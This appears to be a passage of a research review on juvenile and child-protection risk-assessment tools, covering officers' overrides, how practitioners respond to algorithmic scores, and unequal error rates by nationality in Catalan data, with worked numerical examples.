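*Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) examined a weighted statewide sample of 11,008 youths in Ohio. The tool's original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels after overrides, but according to *Risk Assessment Overrides*, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. Officers had overridden only 7% of the assessments, so a large effect was hardly possible.

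In Québec, where practitioners changed about a third of the risk levels, Parent and colleagues found that overrides did not improve prediction. In 2016, Schmidt and colleagues found that accuracy fell for youths when officers had raised their risk level, whether or not their offences were sexual. In a larger 2024 study by Schmidt and colleagues, the YLS/CMI predicted general reoffending well across the whole sample, with a large effect, but no better than chance for youths when officers had changed their risk level.

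That last result may not be as bad as it sounds. A rate of 10.8% means about 136 youths, and if half of them reoffended, an AUC would have to be about 0.60 to differ reliably from 0.5. Measuring accuracy only among youths whom officers have moved is also a problem. If officers moved them all to high risk, everyone would have the same new level and its AUC would be exactly 0.5, even if every move was right.

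*Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined the adult counterpart of the YLS/CMI in a sample of 3,646 and found that upward and downward overrides gave different results. Officers changed the risk levels of only 237 people and, unusually, lowered more (144) than they raised (93). For those 237, the AUC was lower after the override than before.

The federal study is large enough to separate different kinds of override. Officers changed the level for 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and raised it in about 99% of those cases. Nearly half of the changes were for sex offenders, because federal policy at the time let officers raise their level regardless of score. For this group the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, largely because 93% of them ended up at the highest level. The 13,228 discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgement, and for them the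 AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

The table shows how many people with discretionary overrides were arrested within two years. It groups the same people twice, once by the level the tool assigned and once by the level the officer assigned.

| Risk level | Arrested, by the tool's level | Arrested, by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% |
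| High | 18.8% (only 32 people) | 21.7% |

Most of the people officers moved to the low/moderate level came from the low level, and police arrested them about as often as the tool predicted.

### How supervision can make a good override look wrong

The main objection to all these comparisons is that an override changes what happens to the young person as well as the recorded risk level. Suppose that a tool rates 500 youths as moderate risk and 200 as high risk, and that half of the 200 reoffend. Officers raise 100 of the moderate-risk youths to high risk. They have chosen well, because under ordinary supervision 50% of these 100 would reoffend, compared with 35% of the 400 left at moderate risk.

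Closer supervision then cuts the number who reoffend from 50 to 35. The officers had picked the right youths and kept 15 of them from reoffending. But the records show a reoffending rate of 35%, the same as for the moderate group, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the officers had overestimated the risk.

The effect can even reverse the result of an accuracy test. With only two levels,

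AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of reoffenders at high risk − share of non-reoffenders at high risk).

| | AUC of the tool's levels | AUC after the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| If closer supervision had no effect on the 100 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| If it keeps 15 of them from reoffending | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The officers make the same choices in both rows. Those choices improve prediction in the first row, and they seem to worsen it in the second only because the supervision worked.

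The bias can also make overrides look more accurate than they are. McCafferty cites research in which young people offended more when the system handled them at too high a level. If officers wrongly raised the risk level of 100 youths whose true risk of reoffending was 35%, and the intensive programme increased that risk to 50%, the overrides would look correct.

A youth in custody can't miss a court date or commit an offence in the community, so Hamilton and colleagues left out youths detained for 72 hours or more when they tested how well Nebraska's tool predicts. This was sensible for testing the tool, but it removed many of the youths whom officers had detained by overriding the score, so nobody can tell how many of those overrides were necessary.

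The federal researchers respond to the objection by noting that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer it, because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would match however many arrests the extra supervision had prevented. An earlier federal study, which the researchers summarise, found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level. The same is true in the worked example, where the officers were right.

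The size of the gaps in the federal table is better evidence against the objection. If the people whom officers moved to low/moderate really belonged there, their risk of arrest was about 20.6%. One step up in supervision would then have had to prevent nearly two-thirds of their arrests to bring the rate down to 7.6%. Few correctional programmes come close to that. Some of these people may have been a little riskier than their scores indicated, but hardly as risky as the level officers chose for them.

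The researchers also matched people with and without overrides on their scores, age, sex, race and district. Among people under nominally the same level of supervision, those with a discretionary override had about half the odds of arrest of those without one, so supervision cannot easily explain the difference. But in the worked example, the 100 youths also have about half the odds of the other high-risk youths (35% against 50%), although the officers were right to worry about them. The matched comparison therefore suggests that officers moved people up too far, but does not show whether they should have moved them up at all.

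### What happened when parole officers in Georgia overrode the score

To find out whether overrides help, an agency has to compare similar people who received different levels of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell tried this for adults on parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 corresponds to one of three recommended supervision levels. They studied 8,352 parolees with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, which are next to the points where the recommendation changes. Officers had raised the level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

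When officers raised the level, the share of people arrested within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when they followed the score, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. When they lowered it, there was no clear difference. If raising the level caused the lower arrest rate, the supervision objection is a serious one, at least for adults.

The link between being moved up a level and having fewer arrests may not be causal. Assamidanov and Powell stress that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, which would have allowed them to compare the whole caseloads of strict and lenient officers. But their main regressions compare parolees whose level an officer changed with those whose level nobody changed, and officers did not choose whom to move at random. Those they moved up were slightly older and had fewer earlier felony arrests (5.1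 on average, against 5.6) and drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9), but they had more violent convictions and had spent longer in prison. Officers may have been responding to how serious a new offence could be rather than how likely it was. If so, this group might have had fewer arrests anyway.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that any bias makes their estimate too small, because officers move up the people they expect to reoffend. This argument assumes that the officers' expectations were right, which is the point at issue. The estimate also fell from 8.0 points to 6.0 when they added criminal history to the controls, which suggests that selection explains at least part of the estimate.

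The comparison of whole caseloads would work as follows. Suppose that a strict officer raises the level for 30% of her cases and a lenient one for 10%, and that chance alone decides who gets which officer. If 40% of the strict officer's cases reoffend and 43% of the lenient officer's do, the effect of a raised level is

(40 − 43) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −15 percentage points

for the people whose level depends on which officer they get. This is the same reduction as in the worked example, and nobody has to guess what the officers saw in each case. The calculation fails if strict officers also differ in other ways that affect reoffending, such as how they treat the people they supervise. A youth justice agency could reduce that problem by having one officer assess the youth and another supervise him.

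When officers lowered a person's supervision level, the estimated effects ranged from 1.5 points more reoffending to 1.1 points less, and none differed reliably from zero. Officers may have been good at spotting people who could manage with less supervision, or the level of supervision may matter little for people near a threshold. The agency saved effort without an obvious increase in reoffending. Youth studies provide very little evidence on this because officers so rarely lower a young person's level.

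### Workers who saw the wrong score

A technical fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a different test possible. Workers there decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on two statistical models trained on earlier cases. One model predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will call about the child again. Workers see the highest result for any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

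The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores in some cases. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the faulty ones. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

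A later analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used regression to check the result more thoroughly. Workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases with a faulty score. When the score was too low, they generally still sent the case for investigation. They tended slightly to go along with the tool when closing the case needed a supervisor's approval.

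This evidence largely avoids the supervision objection, because the researchers compared the workers' decisions with a corrected score rather than with what later happened to the child. It also concerns a score learned from past cases, which is closer to a machine-learning model for young offenders than the YLS/CMI is, although the setting is child protection. However, the corrected score is itself a prediction, so a worker could have been right to depart from it or wrong to agree with it.

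The kind of error probably explains much of the workers' success. They had heard the call and could look at the same administrative records that fed the model. If the score left out a parent's criminal history because a query had returned zero, a worker could see that history for herself. Ryan's officer could likewise catch the error if the model recorded him as out of school when she had just spoken to his course tutor. She would find it much harder to notice that the model gave school attendance slightly too much weight.

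People catch some kinds of wrong input better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### When an override helps and when it adds noise

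An override is most likely to help when the officer can identify a fact that the score lacks or has wrong. Examples include a blank item, a record that belongs to another boy, or Ryan's new course, if it began after the model's data ended. The case for an override is much weaker when her reason is the punch or last year's truancy, since the model has already used both. Agencies could ask officers to state which kind of reason they have, but with a machine-learning score this works only if officers can see the model's inputs.

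Overrides also add noise when an agency applies them to a whole category of people, as the federal policy for sex offenders did. Moving nearly everyone to the highest level removes the differences the tool had found between them. An agency that thinks its tool underestimates the risk for such a group should test that on past cases and, if necessary, recalibrate the tool. The federal courts have since told officers to complete a thorough background investigation before setting a supervision level for people convicted of sex offences.

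Officers sometimes override a score for reasons other than how likely a boy is to reoffend. An officer may want to watch him closely because a new offence could be very violent, even if it is unlikely, or because his court order includes electronic monitoring that takes time to manage. Both can be good reasons for more supervision, but neither makes him more likely to reoffend. If she records them by raising his risk level, later readers will overestimate how likely he is to reoffend, and a model trained on those levels could learn the same mistake. The form should let her change the supervision without changing the risk level.

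Banning overrides would probably not remove officers' discretion. The federal researchers warn that officers who can't override a score may change the item scores to get the level they want, or supervise low-risk people more closely than their level requires. They prefer to keep overrides but use them sparingly, and cite tool developers who suggest limiting them to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. A limit would have reduced the noise in Nebraska and Québec, but a limit alone cannot distinguish an officer who has found a wrong record from one who is counting truancy twice.

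## How practitioners respond to a score: trust, deference and resistance

An override rate counts only the cases in which an officer formally departs from a score. She can also adopt a score without checking it, let it influence her own estimate or never look at it, and agency records may not show which she did. Experiments and recordings of meetings reveal more. Professionals tend to say they are wary of scores, yet many shift their estimates towards a score once they see it. In recorded meetings, child-protection teams rarely changed a decision because of a score. Even so, two randomised trials in child protection found better results for children when staff could see a score.

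### What the weight of advice measures

Researchers who write about trust in algorithms may be measuring any of four things: what practitioners say they think of a score, how far they change an estimate after seeing it, whether they change it in the right cases, or whether their decisions improve. Ryan's officer could say she distrusts the model and still raise her estimate when she sees its 45%. She could make the same adjustment for every boy, whether or not his score is right. She could also improve all her estimates without changing what any boy receives.

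A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (score − initial estimate).

If an officer first puts a boy's risk at 30%, then sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight she gives the score is (50 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 0.67, because she has moved two-thirds of the way to it. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

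The weight does not show whether an officer was right to move her estimate towards the score. Suppose she assesses three boys, and for each her first estimate is 30% and the score is 60%. The score is right for two of them, but for the third the model has used another boy's record, and her 30% is right. The table compares five ways she could respond.

| Response | Average weight of advice | Average error (percentage points) |
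|---|---|---|
| Adopts the score only for the two boys for whom it is right | 0.67 | 0 |
| Moves two-thirds of the way for all three | 0.67 | 13 |
| Adopts it for the third boy and one of the others | 0.67 | 20 |
| Adopts it for all three | 1 | 10 |
| Ignores it for all three | 0 | 20 |

Three of these responses place the same average weight on the score, but their errors range from 0 to 20 points. An officer who follows the score for the wrong boys does no better than one who never looks at it.

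Adopting the score for the third boy is over-reliance, because the score is wrong and the practitioner's own judgement was right. Ignoring it for the other two is under-reliance. Automation bias is a general tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate on average than the person. To tell any of these from good judgement, a researcher needs to know how the cases turned out as well as how far people changed their judgements in response to the score.

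The formula also gives misleading results when the officer and the model nearly agree. If her first estimate is 44%, the model's is 45% and her final estimate is 46%, her weight of advice is 2, although she has hardly changed her mind.

Finally, a changed estimate matters to a young person only if it changes a decision. Ryan's officer rated him Moderate, which corresponds to 30%, and his agency recommends intensive probation at 36% or above. She would have to give the model's 45% a weight of at least (36 − 30)/(45 − 30), or 0.4, for it to change her recommendation.

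### How a risk label affects judgements about a young offender

The closest evidence on young offenders comes from an experiment with risk labels. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) recruited 309 judges, magistrates and probation staff from 26 American states, about four-fifths of them probation officers. All read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers varied his race and his rating on a risk tool, which was low, moderate, high or very high, the categories of the YLS/CMI. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. They then learned more about his life and that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation. Finally, they said how likely they were to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend doing so.

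The label had a large effect on participants' estimates of Michael's risk, which averaged 17% when the label was low, 37% when it was moderate and 53% when it was high or very high. But participants disagreed widely about what each label meant, with estimates ranging from 0% to 50% for the low label and from 0% to about 90% for the top two. At Ryan's agency, some of them would have sent a boy labelled low-risk to intensive probation.

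The label had no significant effect on decisions to confine. On average, participants put the chance that they would revoke Michael's probation at 10.5%, and most preferred treatment, an assessment or a warning, whatever his label. Each step up in the label raised their estimate of his chance of reoffending by about 18.5 percentage points, and each extra point in that estimate went with 0.19 points more willingness to confine him. McPhee and colleagues therefore infer that each step indirectly raised willingness to confine by about 3.5 points. However, they randomised only the labels, so the link between estimates and willingness to confine may have another explanation. A severe officer may both expect more crime and favour confinement, even if her estimate does not influence her decision.

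The experiment cannot show how people would have judged Michael without a label, because every participant was shown one. The researchers also excluded 221 people who failed attention checks, including 123 who skipped or wrongly answered the question about his risk level. People who don't notice a label can't defer to it, so the effect among everyone who read about him was probably smaller than the reported effect.

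Juvenile probation officers in Pennsylvania also responded to vignettes, several years into an effort to base their work on a risk and needs tool. Their decisions broadly matched the young person's risk and needs, but they often chose services for low-risk youths and based some interventions on the offence. They apparently did not follow the tool mechanically, despite using it regularly.

No published experiment appears to have compared youth justice practitioners who were given a machine-learning score with colleagues who were not. The evidence on how practitioners respond to such scores therefore comes from work with adult offenders and from child protection.

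### An experiment with adult prisoners in Catalonia

Catalonia's prison service assesses adult prisoners with RisCanvi, a 43-item tool that originally used weights chosen by experts. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested how people responded to a version whose weights a computer had learned from 597 past cases. The learned version had an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending, compared with 0.72 for the original.

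The participants were 541 lay people recruited online, 25 students and professionals in data science, and 43 people with relevant expertise, nearly all of them professionals recruited through Catalonia's Justice Department. Each read the same 11 cases, based on real prisoners, and predicted the risk of return to prison within two years. They then saw the model's prediction and could revise their own. A control group of lay people never saw the model's predictions.

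The table gives the average AUC before and after people saw the model's prediction, shown as a percentage. The model's AUC on the same 11 cases was 0.75.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Lay people, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science students | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, main group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
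| Justice professionals, later group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Most groups improved, and the justice professionals improved most. The lay people who saw the model's predictions improved on their first attempts by 0.08, but they finished only 0.01 to 0.02 above the lay control groups, which reached 0.65 without any help. Portela and colleagues suggest that the lay people who saw predictions put less effort into their first answers because they expected help. The professionals had no control group, so some of their improvement may have the same explanation.

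The experiment was also too small to show whether professionals with a score do better than the model alone. Only three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, which leaves 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender to rank, so ranking one more pair correctly raises a person's AUC by 0.04. Only six professionals in the later group saw percentages.

People's stated preferences about automation were a poor guide to their behaviour. Nearly all the justice experts in the main group wanted a system that only suggested options or let the expert choose an alternative. Yet they revised their predictions in 37% of cases, more often than lay people (26%) or data specialists (13%). After the experiment, most of the groups who had seen the model's predictions wanted less automation than before, even though those predictions had usually made them more accurate.

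Participants showed little sign of knowing when to revise their estimates towards the model's. Their revisions depended less on whether the model had overestimated, underestimated or correctly estimated the risk than on how many cases they had already seen. In later discussions, data scientists said that when they disagreed with the model, they moved halfway to its estimate, a weight of advice of 0.5. The professionals said that they sometimes did the same but kept their own estimate when they felt confident. Relying on confidence in this way is a good rule only if they are more confident when they are right, which the experiment did not establish.

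The professionals also said that, when using RisCanvi at work, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the result matched their view of the prisoner. An agency might then take the agreement between practitioner and tool as evidence of trust, even though the practitioner had adjusted the ratings to produce it.

Other professionals show a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. In three survey experiments, police and legal professionals said they were sceptical of algorithms but were willing to use their recommendations in their own decisions. Asking probation officers whether they like a proposed model would therefore reveal little about how much they would use it.

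### Child-protection teams at work

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Those teams looked at the score after reaching a provisional decision.

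When the score agreed with their decision, workers accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained why it must be misleading. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned not to investigate until it saw a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other).

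The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong one. Within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation could rise by about 80% or fall by about 60% for every ten points on the scale. They do not say how many of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of decisions that changed is unknown.

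Some of the workers' criticisms were sound, although accepting a score when it agrees with you and criticising it when it doesn't looks like confirmation bias. The model used family history and ignored the current report. A family with no history would therefore get a low score even if the mother had just injured her child, and the workers were right to disregard the score in such cases. Other criticisms rested on mistakes, such as expecting parents' criminal records to raise the score when the model didn't use them. Some workers admitted they had not read the training material. The workers therefore had a good general reason to depart from the score but often didn't know enough to say when it applied.

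*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a larger study that measured the effect on decisions over a longer period. In a large county in the western United States, a technical fault let teams see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the score available, teams investigated slightly fewer low- and medium-risk children and gave some lower-risk families an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They were no more likely to investigate high-risk children. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan has led the development of several such scoring tools.

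The comparison is seriously weakened because morning and afternoon teams saw different kinds of reports, and unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from checking how the teams had differed before the county introduced the score. The result also depends on which cases are compared. Teams investigated 46% of reports when they used the tool and 39% when they did not, but a regression on a smaller sample, with many more controls, suggests that using the tool led to fewer investigations of low- and medium-risk children. These results are compatible with a small effect but don't establish one.

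Haim and Vaithianathan also report that teams consulted the tool more often over time, even as its effect faded. The teams may have learned to anticipate what it would show, or they may have been consulting it because they were supposed to. In either case, an agency that counts how often officers open a score would see rising use and could mistake it for rising influence.

### Two trials in which children did better

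Small changes in decisions can still be valuable if they come in the right cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another large Colorado county, with 4,681 children reported to child protection. Broadly, teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of families before deciding whether to investigate, and the score was left blank for the rest. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

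Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better on an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped these workers by summarising the family's history, which let them concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed. Measured by weight of advice, they might still appear to have ignored the score. Notes of the meetings support Grimon and Mills's argument, because teams with the score wrote more about family structure and changes in circumstances. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases. Ryan's officer might similarly take the 45% as a summary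 of his file and spend more of the interview on Ryan's new course and whether he still sees his two friends.

The result needs replicating, because the improvement in the index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and the researchers had specified the index's parts in advance but not how to combine them. They also estimate that workers with the score did better than the model would have done alone, but they had to simulate the model's decisions because it did not decide for any group of families.

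Supervisors in Northampton County responded differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial there with 4,752 referrals, in which access to a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Reports of maltreatment later fell. These supervisors moved their decisions toward the score and the Colorado teams did not, yet both trials found benefits, so an agency can't judge a hybrid design by how closely its officers follow the score.

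Neither trial shows that a score would help young offenders. A child-protection team has minutes to decide, usually before anyone has visited the family, so a summary of the records may save it a lot of effort. A probation officer writing a pre-sentence report has more time and has already met the boy. The harm from a mistake also differs, because a mistaken investigation is unpleasant for a family, but a mistaken recommendation of custody can take a boy out of school.

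### Why some practitioners ignore a score

Practitioners sometimes resist a score because they know what it leaves out. For a study published in 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used the Allegheny County screening tool. The workers relied on it less when they knew something about the family that it could not capture. They also knew that it predicted events over two years, while they had to decide whether a child was safe now. In other interviews from the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that workers deliberately compensated for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

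These accounts help to explain why Allegheny workers often departed from faulty scores, but interviews show only what workers believe they do. A worker who thinks she is correcting for what a model misses may also be double-counting facts already in the score, as officers often did when they overrode actuarial tools.

Practitioners may also resist a tool for reasons that have little to do with its algorithm. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool for sentencing adults. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this. Counties had their own customs for pre-sentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. Many judges also found it unhelpful.

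Youth courts could easily produce the same result. A judge who already has a detailed report on a boy's family, schooling and attitude may see nothing useful in an extra number. In Singapore, where the judge can discuss the report with the probation officer, a score would have an effect only if it changed that discussion. A more accurate model would not solve this problem.

### What might make practitioners defer

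Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. The Catalan experiment offers some evidence of this. Participants moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it, and their initial estimates also came closer to the model's as they worked through the cases. However, they may have been learning how high the risks usually were, which would be a sensible reason to move. The Douglas County teams decided before they saw the score and seldom changed their minds, so forming a view first may offer some protection against anchoring. This can't fully explain why the teams seldom changed their minds, because the Catalan professionals also made their own predictions first and still revised more than a third of them.

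The way an agency presents a score can itself affect decisions. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the screen showed a colour as well as a number. Children just above the line between orange and red were more likely to receive an investigation than children just below it, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Most of the other lines showed no similar jump, so this one might be due to chance.

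People also seem to prefer simple numbers to accurate ones. The screens in both Colorado counties showed the probability of foster care, but teams discussed only the score out of 20. The probability does not rise evenly with the score. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%, so a worker who read 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance would greatly overestimate the risk. A youth justice agency that turned Ryan's 45% into a score out of ten could create the same confusion.

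Fear of blame should make practitioners defer to high scores more than to low ones. If an officer ignores a high score and a serious offence follows, anyone can find the record of that decision. The two decisions that changed in Douglas County fit this pattern, and one team there worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor would reverse its decision not to investigate. The placements in Northampton County also fit, although supervisors there may simply have recognised the children in most danger. The western county does not fit, because the score mainly led teams there to do less about lower-risk children, and a low score may have given workers the confidence to leave a family alone.

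Workload is the least tested explanation, because none of these studies varied how many cases people had. The Douglas County teams spent only about 12 minutes on each report and still disagreed with the score freely. But they worked in groups, where someone can object, and a busy probation officer working alone might behave differently.

### What might make them discount it

If opaque models put practitioners off, explanations should increase their use of a score. In the first round of the Catalan experiment, some lay people saw only the model's risk category, while others also saw a percentage and the factors that had most influenced it. The AUC rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.02 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The model was unusually poor on the cases in that round, with an AUC of 0.61, so even a good explanation could have done little to raise the AUC.

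The child-protection studies suggest that practitioners need to know what information a model leaves out more than they need to know how it works. The Douglas County workers could not have explained the statistics, but they knew that the score did not take the current report into account, which gave them a valid reason to disregard the score in some cases. Their mistake about criminal records could have led them to discount a high score that they should have taken seriously.

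The effect of visible errors, which earlier experiments linked to algorithm aversion, is harder to assess. The Catalan participants became less keen on automation, but this does not show how people react to known errors, because nobody told them whether the model was right on the 11 test cases. They had only seen it disagree with them. Probation officers would often be in the same position because they get so little feedback. The errors they do hear about will probably be low scores followed by serious offences.

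## Which young people bear the errors

Officers rarely hear about false alarms, and some groups of young people suffer more of them than others. Among youths in Catalonia who did not reoffend, machine-learning models wrongly flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spaniards. Practitioners' SAVRY ratings were more even overall. Much of the models' gap arises mathematically when police rearrest one group more often than another, so how unfair it is depends largely on why the rearrest rates differ.

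### Error rates in Catalonia

Tolan and colleagues compared error rates by nationality and sex for the same 855 young people they had used to test accuracy. For each model, they chose the cut-off score that best balanced flagging reoffenders against not flagging others. For the practitioners' overall rating, only High counted as a flag. They divided the false positive rate for foreign youths by the rate for Spanish youths, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. They treated ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from American law and has no legal standing in Catalonia.

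The ratio was close to 2 for the models that used background facts such as age and earlier offences. These models also missed a smaller share of foreign reoffenders than of Spanish ones. The SAVRY total and the practitioners' overall rating generally stayed within the acceptable range for foreign youths as a group.

That average concealed that the SAVRY total wrongly flagged youths from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, more often than Spanish youths. The gap was wider in the practitioners' overall rating. Latin American youths fared about as well as Spanish youths on both measures. Practitioners seem to have widened the gap for Maghrebi youths when they moved from the individual items to an overall rating.

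However, only about 57 Maghrebi youths in the sample did not reoffend, so different ratings for six of them would change the group's false positive rate by more than ten percentage points. The margins of error that Tolan and colleagues show are too narrow, because they reflect variation across 50 reruns of the training but not the variation that would come from sampling different young people.

### How unequal base rates produce unequal errors

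Suppose a share p of a group reoffends and a model flags a share TPR of those reoffenders (the true positive rate). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged youths who do reoffend. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR.

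Only the term p/(1 − p) depends directly on the base rate, and it rises quickly with p. In the Catalan sample, 46% of foreign youths and 32% of Spanish youths reoffended. The table assumes that the model works equally well for both groups in two respects. In each group, it flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the youths it flags reoffend.

| Per 1,000 youths in each group | Foreign | Spanish |
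|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 460 | 320 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 276 | 192 |
| Non-reoffenders | 540 | 680 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 184 | 128 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 19% |

The ratio is 1.8, close to what Tolan and colleagues observed, even though this example treats foreign and Spanish youths with the same score identically. The 60% figures are illustrative and slightly overstate the performance of a model with an AUC of 0.70.

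If an agency required a false positive rate of 19% for both groups and wanted 60% of the flags in each group to be right, the model could flag only about 33% of foreign reoffenders, compared with 60% of Spanish ones. Tolan and colleagues cite proofs by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that no realistic model can satisfy several such measures of fairness at once when base rates differ.

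The same arithmetic shows a drawback of the SAVRY's evenness. Foreign youths scored 16.3 on average and Spanish youths 15.3, out of a possible 48. The foreign youths scored higher for delinquent friends and disrupted care in childhood, but lower for anger and attention problems. Such similar totals can't reflect a 14-percentage-point difference in reoffending. If the SAVRY flagged 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders in each group, a flag would be right 56% of the time for foreign youths but only 41% of the time for Spanish ones. Spanish youths could then reasonably complain that a flag overstated their risk.

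Errors can be unequal because base rates differ between groups, but also because a model ranks the members of one group less accurately, as the New South Wales models did for Indigenous youths.

### Why removing nationality does not remove the gap

Leaving nationality out of the model may not remove the difference in errors, because the model can still use province of residence, age and earlier offences. These may differ between foreign and Spanish youths and so carry some of the same information. The models trained only on SAVRY data did not use nationality, yet they still wrongly flagged Maghrebi youths more often than Spanish ones. Leaving nationality out also does not change the base rates.

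Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, used the same Catalan data to investigate the causes. They altered the training data in two ways to diagnose the problem, not to recommend a cure. One method added cases until foreign and Spanish youths had the same base rate. The other, called learning fair representations, transformed all the inputs so they no longer revealed which group a youth belonged to.

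Both methods brought the ratio for foreign youths close to equality when the model used background facts. Equalising the base rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01, and transforming the inputs lowered it by about 0.06. Much of the improvement came from making more mistakes about Spanish youths. When the model used background facts and SAVRY data together, transforming the inputs improved the ratio only by raising the false positive rate for Spanish youths, and did not lower the rate for foreign ones.

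Equalising the base rates had much less effect on models trained only on SAVRY data, so Miron and colleagues conclude that base rates explain only part of the disparity. Even with equal base rates for foreign youths as a whole, Maghrebi youths remained at a disadvantage, while one model began to favour Latin Americans over Spaniards. Similar corrections for sex sometimes went too far and left girls with more false alarms than boys, probably because the sample included only 108 girls.

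Disparities also varied with the type of input. The ten most influential inputs in the ordinary logistic regression were all fixed facts, such as sex, nationality, province and criminal record. Models that relied more on SAVRY items, many of which a young person can change, had smaller disparities. Miron and colleagues also object to fixed inputs on principle, because a young person cannot improve a score based only on things he cannot change. If Ryan found new friends and kept up his course, a model built on his age and offence would still return 45%.

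However, changeable inputs may also have a racial gap. According to *The Efficacy of Juvenile Court Supervision in Addressing Youth Risks and Needs* (2025), YLS/CMI scores fell during court supervision, but they fell less for Black boys than for White boys. If the programmes suit Black boys less well, a model that lowers its risk estimate when a young person makes progress will lower it less for Black boys.

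### What rearrest records measure

The Catalan base rates count rearrests, and Tolan and colleagues warn that stricter policing of a minority could inflate its rate. Suppose that 80% of each group reoffended, and that police caught 58% of the foreign reoffenders but only 40% of the Spanish ones. The records would then show rates of 46% and 32%. In general, policing would account for the whole gap if police were about 1.44 times as likely to catch a foreign reoffender as a Spanish one, but the data cannot show whether they were.

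A test of calibration would not expose the problem, because it would check the predictions against the same arrests. An officer would not easily notice it either, because a boy's file does not show how many police officers patrol his street. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could spot some faulty scores by looking at the family's records.

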